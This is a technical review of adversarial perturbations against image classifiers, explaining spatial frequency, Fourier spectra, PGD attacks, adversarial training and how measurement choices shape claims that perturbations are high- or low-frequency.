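# Why adversarial perturbations look like noise to people: spatial frequency, smoothness and the features networks learn

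## Adversarial perturbations and spatial frequency: the basic ideas

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In image recognition, the change is usually too faint for a person to see, and it looks like coloured static when magnified. This describes attacks on standard models, which are trained on unmodified images with no defence. Attacks on robust models, which are trained to resist such changes, look different. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, ran the same attack on both kinds of model with the same limit on the size of the change. The images altered to fool standard models looked to people like noisy copies of the originals, while those altered to fool robust models showed visible features of another class and could often pass for members of it.

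This contrast is often summarized by saying that standard models are vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations and robust models to low-frequency ones. Measurements support part of this claim, but researchers dispute how far it holds. Understanding the dispute requires some terms from the study of adversarial attacks and from image analysis.

### Attacks, budgets and robust training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered the effect and named the altered images "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that made the network output it. They got AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs, to label a range of pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in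 an ordinary digital image.

Although these changes look like noise, random noise of the same size does very little. In a test on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered digits also fooled other networks, including some trained on separate data, so the vulnerability is not specific to one training run. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) later showed that adding a single faint pattern to almost any photograph usually changes a network's answer.

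Most later work fixes the size of the change and asks for the most damaging one. Let x be the image, y its correct label and θ the model's internal parameters. The loss L is a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The perturbation δ is then the solution of

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size, and ε is the perturbation budget. Most papers use one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Neither is a model of human sight. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) describes the norm as a proxy for perceptibility, which is itself subjective.

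Most of the evidence comes from two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as cat and truck, and its colour images are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. ImageNet in its usual form has 1,000 classes, and its photographs are typically fed to models at 224 by 224 pixels. The customary ℓ∞ budgets, which *VanillaBench* (2026) also uses, are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can move every colour value up or down by up to eight steps out of 255. This is far more than an attacker needs to fool a standard model. Tsipras and colleagues trained a standard CIFAR-10 classifier that got 92.2% of clean test images right, but under 1% at a budget of 2/255 and none at 8/255.

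The usual way to look for the worst δ is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, which tells the attacker which way to nudge every pixel to make the loss rise. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ].

The attacker moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings any value that differs from the original by more than ε back within that limit, and the two steps repeat. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the earlier "fast gradient sign" attack, which takes a single step of size ε, and attributed networks' vulnerability to their nearly linear behaviour. Because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as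 far in one step as a pixel that affects it strongly. The look of an ℓ∞ perturbation therefore depends on the attack procedure as well as the model.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

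In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of images with PGD, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. With seven PGD steps per image and a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues obtained a CIFAR-10 model that scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same kind of network scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, 7.9 percentage points higher than after adversarial training.

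Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within the budget. It can overstate a model's resistance but not understate it, because a better attack may exist. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* score between 27% and 64%. On ImageNet, the four strong models used in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) scored between 42% and 62%. Two were convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across an image, and two were vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others. "Robust" is therefore a relative term, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that networks remain nowhere near as robust as human vision in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

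Tsipras and colleagues made the pictures in the opening comparison with much larger perturbations than usual, because the changes at ordinary budgets are too faint to inspect. Their CIFAR-10 images used an ℓ2 budget of 4.7, fifteen times the 0.314 used in training. The standard and robust models received the same budget, so size cannot explain why the standard models' pictures look like grain and the robust models' look like objects. However, the recognisable shapes come from perturbations well beyond those the robust models had learned to resist.

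### Images as sums of waves

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image. A clear sky fading towards the horizon varies slowly and has low spatial frequency, while the weave of a shirt varies quickly and has high spatial frequency. The unit is cycles per pixel or cycles per image. The highest frequency a pixel grid can show along a row is half a cycle per pixel, where the pixels alternate between light and dark.

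The two-dimensional Fourier transform makes this exact. Any digital image is a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing, direction, strength and position. The transform measures how much of one wave an image contains by multiplying the image by that wave pixel by pixel and adding up the products. The total is large if the image tends to be bright where the wave is bright, but the products cancel if the two are unrelated. Doing this with a cosine and a sine version of every wave gives a list of coefficients from which the original image can be rebuilt without loss. The squared size of a coefficient is the energy, or power, at that frequency, and the spectrum is the distribution of energy over all frequencies. Plots of a spectrum usually place the lowest frequencies at the centre and the highest at the edges.

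The discrete cosine transform is similar to the Fourier transform but uses only cosines. The Fourier transform treats an image as if it repeated forever like a tile, which creates an artificial jump where the right edge meets the next copy's left edge. The cosine transform in effect mirrors the image at its borders, which avoids the jump. For most questions about adversarial perturbations, the two transforms lead to similar conclusions.

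Once an image is a list of coefficients, filtering it is simple. A low-pass filter sets the high-frequency coefficients to zero and rebuilds the image, which comes out blurred. A high-pass filter removes the low frequencies and leaves edges and fine texture.

Photographs have a characteristic spectrum. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, measured six outdoor scenes with no man-made objects and found that amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency, so power fell roughly as 1/f². Each wave therefore carries about a quarter of the power of a wave at half its frequency. But there are more waves at higher frequencies, so each octave (a doubling of frequency) holds about the same total energy. Field did not expect every scene to follow the rule and named a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions. As an average,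 though, the rule holds up well. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts a test in which the vision scientist Daniel Ruderman reduced every grey-scale image in a collection to pure black and white, and the correction to the exponent of 2 changed only from 0.19 to 0.20.

White noise, in which every pixel varies independently, has a flat spectrum, meaning that each wave carries the same power on average. Most waves on a pixel grid are fine ones, so about three-quarters of the noise's energy lies at frequencies beyond half the maximum in the horizontal direction, the vertical direction or both. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explicitly define "high" and "low" frequency relative to natural images, and by that definition even white noise is high-frequency. A perturbation can therefore have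 much more fine detail than a photograph even if its power is spread evenly across all frequencies. Part of the disagreement over measured spectra arises because some researchers compare perturbations with natural images and others compare them with white noise.

### Equal budgets, unequal smoothness

A row of eight pixels is enough to check whether the limit on the size of the perturbation itself pushes an attack towards grainy patterns. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most one unit and considers two patterns.

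| Changes to the eight pixels | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm | Summed squared differences between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1 | √8 ≈ 2.83 | 4 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1 | √8 ≈ 2.83 | 28 |

The two patterns have the same norms because both norms depend only on the sizes of the changes, not their positions. The last column measures roughness. The first pattern has one jump between neighbours, of size 2, so its roughness is 2² = 4. The second has seven such jumps, so its roughness is 28. The Fourier transform also separates the two patterns. About 85% of the first pattern's energy is at one cycle per row and the rest is at three cycles. All of the second pattern's energy is at four cycles, the highest frequency that eight pixels can represent.

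The budget, then, favours neither smoothness nor the finest possible grain. If the attacker uses the full allowance at every pixel, there are 256 possible patterns of plus and minus, and their average roughness is 14, halfway between zero and the maximum. Only 16 of the 256 have one jump or fewer. An attack that ignored how the pixels are arranged would nearly always produce an irregular pattern, and on a full-sized image a smooth result would be far less likely still. So the smooth perturbations of robust models need explaining at least as much as the grainy ones of standard models. Since the budget is the same in both cases, the explanation has to come from the models' gradients and the way the attack follows them.

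### Four properties that come apart

Writers often describe perturbations interchangeably as imperceptible, high-frequency, meaningless to people, or "off-manifold", meaning that they point in directions along which natural images hardly vary. These four properties are easy to confuse because they often occur together in attacks on standard models, but each can occur without the others.

Nobody will notice if a whole photograph is brightened by one step out of 255, even though a uniform change has the lowest possible frequency. A pattern can also be easy to see and mean nothing, yet still make a classifier fail. Yin and colleagues added single waves, which look like faint stripes, to ImageNet photographs. Some of these waves pushed error rates above 90% while leaving the content of the picture intact. The standard model was highly sensitive to waves at all but the lowest frequencies, so the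 stripes did not have to be especially fine.

Fine detail that people cannot use may still carry information about the object in an image. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on severely high-pass-filtered photographs, in which the remaining patterns were nearly invisible to people. The models classified more than half of the images correctly, while guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right about 0.1% of the time. These high-frequency patterns were natural, since they came from real photographs.

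A perturbation that looks like noise may also contain a meaningful pattern that is too weak for people to make out. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) starts from the idea that each network adds its own noise to the perturbations it produces. The experimenters computed perturbations of the same image from many networks and averaged them, so that the noise specific to each network tended to cancel. In one case, a recognisable frog shape emerged.

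The off-manifold property has the least to do with appearance, because a perturbation can be off-manifold without being high-frequency. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 20 of the 3,072 dimensions that the pixel values allow. They also started from random noise and adjusted it until a standard network gave "cat", or another class, more than 90% probability. The results still looked like noise to people, and the set of such images varied along about 3,060 dimensions. Almost any direction an attacker might pick is therefore off-manifold, including most of the smooth ones. On a CIFAR-10 image, the waves below half the maximum frequency in both directions span about 768 dimensions, and a 20-dimensional set of natural images can account for only a small part of them.

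## Measured frequency content of adversarial perturbations

To find out which frequencies a model's perturbations contain, researchers attack a large set of images and subtract each original from its altered version. They apply the Fourier transform to every difference and average the size of each coefficient over the set. They average sizes because the waves sit in different positions from image to image, so the raw coefficients would largely cancel. The resulting map shows how strong each wave is in a typical attack.

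Yin and colleagues made such maps for CIFAR-10 with PGD, counting only the attacks that succeeded. Perturbations against the standard model had about the same strength at all frequencies. Those against the adversarially trained model were strongest at low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

Yin and colleagues write in the main text that the standard model's perturbations are more concentrated at high frequencies "relative to the statistics of natural images", but their caption under the map calls the same perturbations uniformly distributed. The two descriptions are compatible because "high" is defined relative to natural images. Without that qualifier, the description in the main text suggests a spectrum that rises towards high frequencies, which the map does not show.

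### A yardstick for "high-frequency"

Comparing a spectrum with that of white noise shows whether it is flat or weighted towards fine detail. On a pixel grid, horizontal and vertical frequencies each run from −0.5 to 0.5 cycles per pixel, so the waves fill a square with an area of 1. White noise has the same average power everywhere in this square. A wave's overall, or radial, frequency is its distance r from the centre, and the waves below r fill a disc of area πr². Half the energy of white noise lies within the disc where πr² = 0.5, so its half-power frequency is r ≈ 0.40 cycles per pixel. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels that follows the 1/f² rule exactly, the half-power frequency is about 0.1, leaving out the average brightness.

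Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images*, measured half-power frequencies for two standard models trained on grey-scale images, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a VGG network on TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images). For each of 1,000 images, they searched for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would produce a wrong label chosen in advance. Their frequencies are radial and in cycles per pixel, so they are directly comparable with the values for white noise.

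| Signal | Half-power frequency (cycles per pixel) |
|---|---|
| Image following the 1/f² rule, 32 by 32 pixels | about 0.1 |
| Perturbations of the VGG on TinyImageNet | 0.316 |
| White noise | 0.40 |
| Perturbations of the ResNet on CIFAR-10 | 0.442 |

The CIFAR-10 perturbations have slightly more of their energy in fine detail than white noise does. Half of their energy lies above 0.442 cycles per pixel, compared with 39% for white noise, so waves above that frequency have, on average, about 1.6 times the power of waves below it. In a 1/f² image of the same size, by comparison, a wave with one cycle across the picture has 256 times the power of a wave with 16 cycles. A factor of 1.6 would be hard to see on a map like the one Yin and colleagues published, especially because they plotted the size of the coefficients rather than the squared size, which reduces the factor to below 1.3. "Uniform"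 and "slightly high-frequency" are therefore both fair descriptions of the perturbations that fool standard CIFAR-10 models.

The TinyImageNet perturbations, by contrast, have more low-frequency energy than white noise. Half of their energy lies below 0.316 cycles per pixel, compared with 31% for white noise, though they are still much finer-grained than photographs. The networks differ between the two measurements as well as the datasets, so we can't tell whether the dataset causes the difference.

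Li and colleagues also compared 17 models trained on the colour version of CIFAR-10, seven of them adversarially trained. The robust models all had lower half-power frequencies than the standard baseline. Across all 17, models that required larger changes to fool tended to have lower half-power frequencies. The same relation held among ten ImageNet models, although only two of those were adversarially trained.

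Salvatore and colleagues found a similar contrast in images made from random noise rather than photographs. They adjusted the noise until a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned it to a class, then measured the spectrum of the resulting image. The spectrum was flat for standard models. As robust accuracy rose, it became steeper and moved towards the 1/f² shape, without fully reaching it. The starting noise may account for part of the flatness, but the robust models produced smoother images from the same kind of noise.

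### Datasets and architectures

Frequency measurements on CIFAR-10 generalize poorly to other image datasets. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to the Directions of Fourier Basis Functions*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) found that the spectra of perturbations from the fast gradient sign attack varied with both dataset and architecture. They called it a "common myth" that perturbations tend to be high-frequency. They also took the Fourier transforms of existing universal perturbations for six ImageNet networks, and these perturbations appeared to exploit the networks' sensitivity to low and middle frequencies.

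Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, compared adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, using a ResNet-18 for each. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of the standard model were mostly high-frequency, and adversarial training shifted them toward low frequencies. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, low to middle frequencies already dominated in the standard models, and adversarial training concentrated the spectrum further. The pattern held for a VGG network, for ℓ2 attacks and for models trained on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images. The last result makes it unlikely that CIFAR-10 differs only because its images are small.

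Maiya and colleagues, however, applied the cosine transform to the derivative of the model's highest class score with respect to each pixel of the perturbation, rather than to the perturbation itself. They argue from the chain rule that the result is proportional to the perturbation's own spectrum. This is accurate for a single ℓ2 step along that gradient, but only roughly true for an ℓ∞ attack, which keeps the gradient's signs and discards its sizes. They also displayed the maps with histogram equalisation, which spreads the values evenly over the available range of brightness. This preserves the values' order but not their ratios, so a gentle slope can look as steep as a sharp one. The maps are good evidence of where the strongest frequencies lie, but they do not show how much stronger those frequencies are.

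Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, plotted the spectra of gradients and perturbations and found that the two closely matched. The gradients of standard models were strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low frequencies on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. On ImageNet, they covered a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. The gradients of adversarially trained models were strongest at low frequencies on all three datasets.

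Frequency sensitivity also varied with architecture. Among standard ImageNet models, Inception-v3, a convolutional network, was more sensitive to low frequencies, while a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high ones. Krishnamachari and colleagues then trained models to have gradients mainly at middle frequencies, and the PGD perturbations against those models became concentrated there too. Because they changed the gradients deliberately, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that the frequencies of a model's gradients affect those of its perturbations.

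Newer models show a similar difference between datasets. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) ran 20-step PGD at the usual budgets against a standard classifier, an adversarially trained one, and one built on a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise from pictures. The researchers left the diffusion model's internal features unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on them.

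On CIFAR-10, the perturbations against the diffusion-based classifier had little high-frequency content and resembled those against the robust model. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than a standard model did, but it was less resistant than the robust model and still needed adversarial training to be competitive at larger perturbation budgets. Smooth perturbations therefore do not prove that a classifier is strongly robust.

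On ImageNet, the perturbations against a standard vision transformer had less high-frequency content than those against the standard CIFAR-10 model. Their middle frequencies were still stronger than those of the perturbations against the other two ImageNet classifiers. This fits the pattern Maiya and colleagues reported. The result for the diffusion-based classifier is harder to interpret because its diffusion model works on a compressed code rather than on pixels. Huang, Chen and Lin note that the network producing the code may affect the perturbation's spectrum. They scaled each spectrum separately to run from 0 to 1, so their maps show differences in the shapes of the spectra but not in the total strength of the perturbations.

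### How measurement choices change the picture

Some researchers report the average energy per coefficient at each radial frequency. Others, including Krishnamachari and colleagues, report the total energy in each ring, and larger rings contain more coefficients. On a 32-by-32 image, the ring at 2 cycles per image has 12 coefficients and the ring at 15 cycles has 84, so white noise would show seven times as much energy in the outer ring although its spectrum is flat. Beyond 16 cycles, the rings extend past the edges of the square of available frequencies, so only the parts in its corners count and the totals fall. A high-frequency peak in a ring plot for CIFAR-10 is therefore compatible with the nearly flat map of Yin and colleagues. The differences between datasets do not result from the choice between averages and totals, because Krishnamachari and colleagues used totals for all of them.

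Measuring the perturbation relative to the image has a larger effect on the result. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) measures the percentage change in the amplitude of each of the image's frequency components. Photographs have weak high frequencies, so a perturbation that is equally strong at every frequency produces much larger percentage changes at high frequencies. If the image's amplitude falls as 1/f, the same added amplitude produces a percentage change 16 times larger at 16 cycles than at one.

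*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar measure, the logarithm of the ratio between the attacked image's amplitude and the original's, and found the main differences at middle to high frequencies for both standard and adversarially trained models. This is compatible with the finding that robust models have low-frequency perturbations, because the ratio measures change relative to the image's own amplitude, not the size of the perturbation itself. At low frequencies the image's coefficient is usually much larger than the perturbation's, and the perturbation may raise or lower the combined amplitude, so the changes tend to average out. Where the image's amplitude is small, even a small perturbation raises it noticeably.

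A relative measure may also make datasets look more alike than they are. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) compares clean and attacked images band by band, using wavelets, which are short waves confined to one part of an image. Across ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with four networks and two attacks, similarity was consistently lowest in the same few bands, which were the finer subdivisions of the low-frequency range. This seems at odds with the results of Maiya and colleagues, but similarity within a band depends on how much image content the band holds as well as on the perturbation. Photographs in different collections have similar spectra, so some of the agreement across datasets may come from the photographs.

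The sign step in ℓ∞ attacks alters the spectrum as well. Maiya and colleagues point out that it moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies. If the gradient is a single smooth wave across eight pixels, its signs form the pattern of four pluses and four minuses described earlier, which has about 15% of its energy at three cycles per row instead of one. For irregular gradients there is a simple formula, provided that the values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. If the gradients at two pixels have correlation ρ, then their signs have correlation

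(2/π) · arcsin ρ.

Taking the sign of the gradient reduces a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring pixels to 0.71 and weakens one of −0.5 to −0.33, while a correlation of zero stays at zero. This makes the spectrum flatter for both smooth and very fine gradients, so a one-step ℓ∞ perturbation looks more like white noise than the original gradient does. The sign step cannot explain the difference between standard and robust models under the same attack, but it can make that difference look smaller.

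Whether a spatial frequency counts as high depends on image resolution. The limit of half a cycle per pixel corresponds to 16 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image and 112 across a 224-pixel ImageNet image. On ImageNet, 16 cycles across the image is only 0.07 cycles per pixel. An ImageNet perturbation in the middle of the range, at 0.2 cycles per pixel, has about 45 cycles across the image, which is finer relative to an object that fills the frame than anything a CIFAR-10 image can contain. "Low to middle" frequencies reported on ImageNet are therefore low relative to the pixel grid, but may still be fine detail relative to the object.

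The boundary between low and high frequencies also varies across studies. Maiya and colleagues divide the spectrum into 64 bands and call roughly the lower half low, which would include about half the energy of white noise. When Krishnamachari and colleagues train models to prefer certain frequencies, they count only the inner third of the radius as low, which would include about 9% of that energy.

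The spectrum also depends on the attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that changes the compressed code from which a generative network rebuilds the image, rather than changing pixels directly. The resulting perturbations were concentrated close to zero frequency, while the pixel-based attacks in the same comparison kept more energy at middle and high frequencies. The generative network's decoder produces smooth, structured changes whichever classifier is under attack. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics of adversarial perturbations are not well defined until someone specifies how the attacker constructs them. Measured spectra mostly describe PGD and its relatives, and other successful attacks may have different spectra.

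### What a spectrum leaves out

An averaged spectrum shows how strong each wave is but not where its crests lie, and the recognisable shapes in an image depend heavily on how the crests line up. Shifting the waves in a photograph at random, while keeping their strengths the same, produces a cloudy texture with no objects in it but an identical spectrum. So the similarity between the spectra of robust models' perturbations and natural images does not show that the perturbations depict anything.

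Nor does a spectrum reveal which part of a perturbation causes the error. For a small perturbation δ, the change in the loss is approximately the sum over all pixels of the gradient times the change. With suitably scaled Fourier coefficients, the same sum can run over waves:

ΔL ≈ Σ Re[ ĝ(f)* · δ̂(f) ].

Here ĝ(f) and δ̂(f) are the coefficients of the gradient and the perturbation at frequency f, the star marks the complex conjugate, and Re takes the real part. A wave contributes a lot only if it is strong in both the gradient and the perturbation and its crests line up in the two. In a single ℓ2 step the perturbation is a multiple of the gradient, so each wave's contribution is proportional to its energy and the spectrum shows which frequencies raise the loss. This proportionality fails for a sign step, which adds energy at frequencies where the gradient may be weak. The formula is an approximation,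 since a network's response to a combination of waves can differ from the sum of its responses to each.

Researchers therefore have to remove parts of the perturbation and measure the effect. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, filtered PGD perturbations and added what remained to clean images. For a standard CIFAR-10 model, the high-frequency part did more damage than a low-frequency part with the same number of coefficients, but on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet the low-frequency part did more. Chen and colleagues instead filtered whole attacked images and compared architectures on the same datasets. The damage came mainly from middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, and from low and middle frequencies in vision transformers.

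## Tests that confine attacks or images to one frequency band

Researchers restrict the search for a perturbation to one frequency band to learn what an attacker limited to that band could achieve. Filtering a finished perturbation doesn't show this, only which part of that perturbation fooled the network. Researchers also filter the images that networks learn from, to see how much information about an object each band holds.

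### What networks can learn from filtered images

Yin and colleagues trained some ImageNet models that classified more than half of their images correctly from fine detail alone. They also trained and tested models on only the lowest frequencies, and these still scored above 30%, although their images looked like simple blobs of colour. A milder low-pass filter lowered a ResNet-50's score only from 76.2% to 70.8%, although it kept just the lowest 45 by 45 frequencies, about 4% of those in a 224-pixel image.

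The two bands therefore hold overlapping information, and a network trained on ordinary photographs could rely on either. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 test images at 12 cycles per image and gave the two parts separately to a ResNet-18 trained on whole images. In the eight examples they selected, the network classified the nearly invisible high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part wrongly, even though the low-frequency part looked almost identical to the original. Because the examples were hand-picked, they don't show how often this happens.

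Wang and colleagues also trained networks on one frequency band only and tested them on unfiltered images. Networks trained on low frequencies scored between 62% and 77%, depending on the cutoff. Those trained on high frequencies scored between 9% and 20%, where guessing gives 10%. The test differs from the one in which Yin and colleagues obtained 50% from fine detail, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. A network trained only on fine detail gets no training on low frequencies, which are by far the strongest part of the signal in an unfiltered photograph. For a network trained on low frequencies, the test images differ less from the training images, because the fine detail they add is weak.

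Networks also learn low frequencies first. After one pass through the data, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 40% of its training images when they contained nothing above 4 cycles. When the experimenters shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise, it learned almost nothing from that band. Wang and colleagues suggest that coarse content predicts the labels most reliably because people choose labels by what they can see.

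How much a network relies on each frequency band depends on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly chosen frequencies deleted, then tested them on intact images. Deleting 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting nearly everything in the highest quarter made little difference except on CIFAR-10. This agrees with the measured spectra, where perturbations for standard CIFAR-10 models had the most fine detail.

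### Fourier heat maps

A Fourier heat map shows how sensitive a trained model is to each frequency. Yin and colleagues take a single wave U with frequency f and length 1, scale it to a fixed ℓ2 norm v, and add it to every test image X:

X′ = X + r · v · U(f).

The factor r is randomly +1 or −1, drawn separately for each colour channel. The experimenters repeat the procedure for every frequency, and the error rate on the altered images at each frequency becomes one point of the map. Unlike an attack, this procedure uses no gradient and does not try to match the wave to the model's weaknesses. The waves are also large, with a norm of 4 on CIFAR-10, about 13 times the ℓ2 budget of 0.314 that Tsipras and colleagues used for adversarial training.

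On CIFAR-10, as on ImageNet, the standard model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with added Gaussian noise both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the very lowest. With random noise confined to the 3-by-3 block of lowest frequencies, the standard model's error rate was less than half that of the other two models.

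The same trade-off appears when images are damaged in natural ways. Under shot noise, the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model classified 82.8% of images correctly, compared with 67.7% for the standard model. In simulated fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, the adversarially trained model scored 72.6% and the standard model 90.0%. A model can therefore be adversarially robust and still be unusually sensitive to large, smooth changes.

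Heat maps do not predict every failure. Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. Its heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the standard model. Fog has a structure that noise with the same spectrum lacks, and the heat map shows only the model's response to one wave at a time.

### Attacks that use only low frequencies

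Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, measured how much weaker an attack becomes without high frequencies. On an ImageNet classifier, they ran a standard attack that searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error, and restricted it to the lowest cosine frequencies in each direction.

| Frequencies allowed in each direction | Free dimensions | Mean squared change (unrestricted = 1) | Success rate |
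|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 1 | 100% |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 2.5 | 100% |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 5.8 | 95.5% |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 5.6 | 56.0% |

With one sixty-fourth of the dimensions, the attack still succeeded on every image. A linear approximation shows how surprising the small cost is. If g is the gradient of the score and g_S the part of it inside the allowed band, the shortest change that moves the score by an amount m has squared length

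m² / ‖g_S‖².

If the gradient's energy were spread evenly over all dimensions, the band would hold 1/64 of it and the squared change would have to be 64 times larger. The actual factor of 2.5 implies that the band holds about 40% of the energy. This is a rough estimate because networks are not linear, but it fits the finding that gradients of standard ImageNet models are strong at low and middle frequencies.

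The lowest eighth of the cosine frequencies extends to 14 cycles across the image, close to the finest detail a CIFAR-10 image can hold.

Maiya and colleagues ran a separate attack for each of 64 frequency bands, although the sign step in ℓ∞ attacks leaks some energy into other frequencies. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks did more damage to the standard model and low-frequency attacks did more damage to the adversarially trained one. The usual summary describes this reversal, but it did not occur on TinyImageNet or ImageNet. On those datasets, adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum and left the order of the bands much the same.

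### Defended models and the visibility of smooth changes

Some defences work mainly against high-frequency perturbations. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested the four best entries from a 2017 competition for defending ImageNet classifiers, each of which put a preprocessing step, such as a learned denoiser or random resizing, in front of an adversarially trained network. They compared attacks confined to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of coefficients in each. Low-frequency attacks always did best, so their advantage does not come merely from having fewer dimensions to search.

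Low-frequency attacks also beat unrestricted ones by a wide margin against the defended models, but restricting the frequencies brought no benefit against undefended models. The defended models were about as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended models were, and the winning entry's denoiser gave no protection against them.

A restricted attack should never beat an unrestricted one, because the unrestricted attacker could choose the same perturbation. When it does, the unrestricted search must have missed a better perturbation. Low-frequency attacks had the clearest advantage when the attacker had only one step, or computed the perturbation on a different model from the one under attack. With ten steps and full access to the adversarially trained network, the two attacks did about equally well. Sharma and colleagues therefore showed that earlier tests had overstated how robust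 these defences were. They leave open whether low-frequency robustness is inherently hard to achieve or whether adversarial training produces too few low-frequency examples.

On CIFAR-10 they found no such advantage. Restricting the attack to the lowest 4 frequencies in each direction cut the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model from 54.6% to 26.5%. They concluded that on such small images, restricting the attack only weakens it. But both rates include the 12.9% of images that the model gets wrong without any attack, so the unrestricted attack added about 42 percentage points of error and the restricted one about 14. The restricted attack therefore caused about a third of the added error using 16 of the 1,024 frequencies, which suggests that much of this robust model's remaining weakness is to smooth changes.

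Whether people can see low-frequency perturbations depends on their size. At an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations were visible and unrestricted ones were not, though the visible ones did not change what the picture showed. Maiya and colleagues describe low-frequency perturbations on TinyImageNet and ImageNet as imperceptible at a budget of 4/255. The perturbations Guo and colleagues used were also invisible, with a root-mean-square size of about 2/255 for the lowest eighth of frequencies.

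### Smooth perturbations that still fool networks

A perturbation can also be hard to see because its smoothness matches that of the image. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, required neighbouring pixels to change by similar amounts in smooth parts of the image, such as a clear sky, but allowed noise in textured areas and abrupt changes at the edges of objects. The perturbations usually remained invisible even after the researchers amplified local contrast, which revealed the grain left by ordinary attacks.

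These perturbations fooled a standard ImageNet network, Inception-v3, on 99% of images. Their average ℓ2 size was 3.00, compared with 4.91 for the same attack without the smoothness requirement. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that an extra constraint made the perturbations smaller. The original attack was probably far from optimal, since an ℓ2 version of PGD with no smoothness requirement succeeded every time with an average size of 1.80. Smooth perturbations therefore have to be larger than those of the best attack, but not by enough to protect the network.

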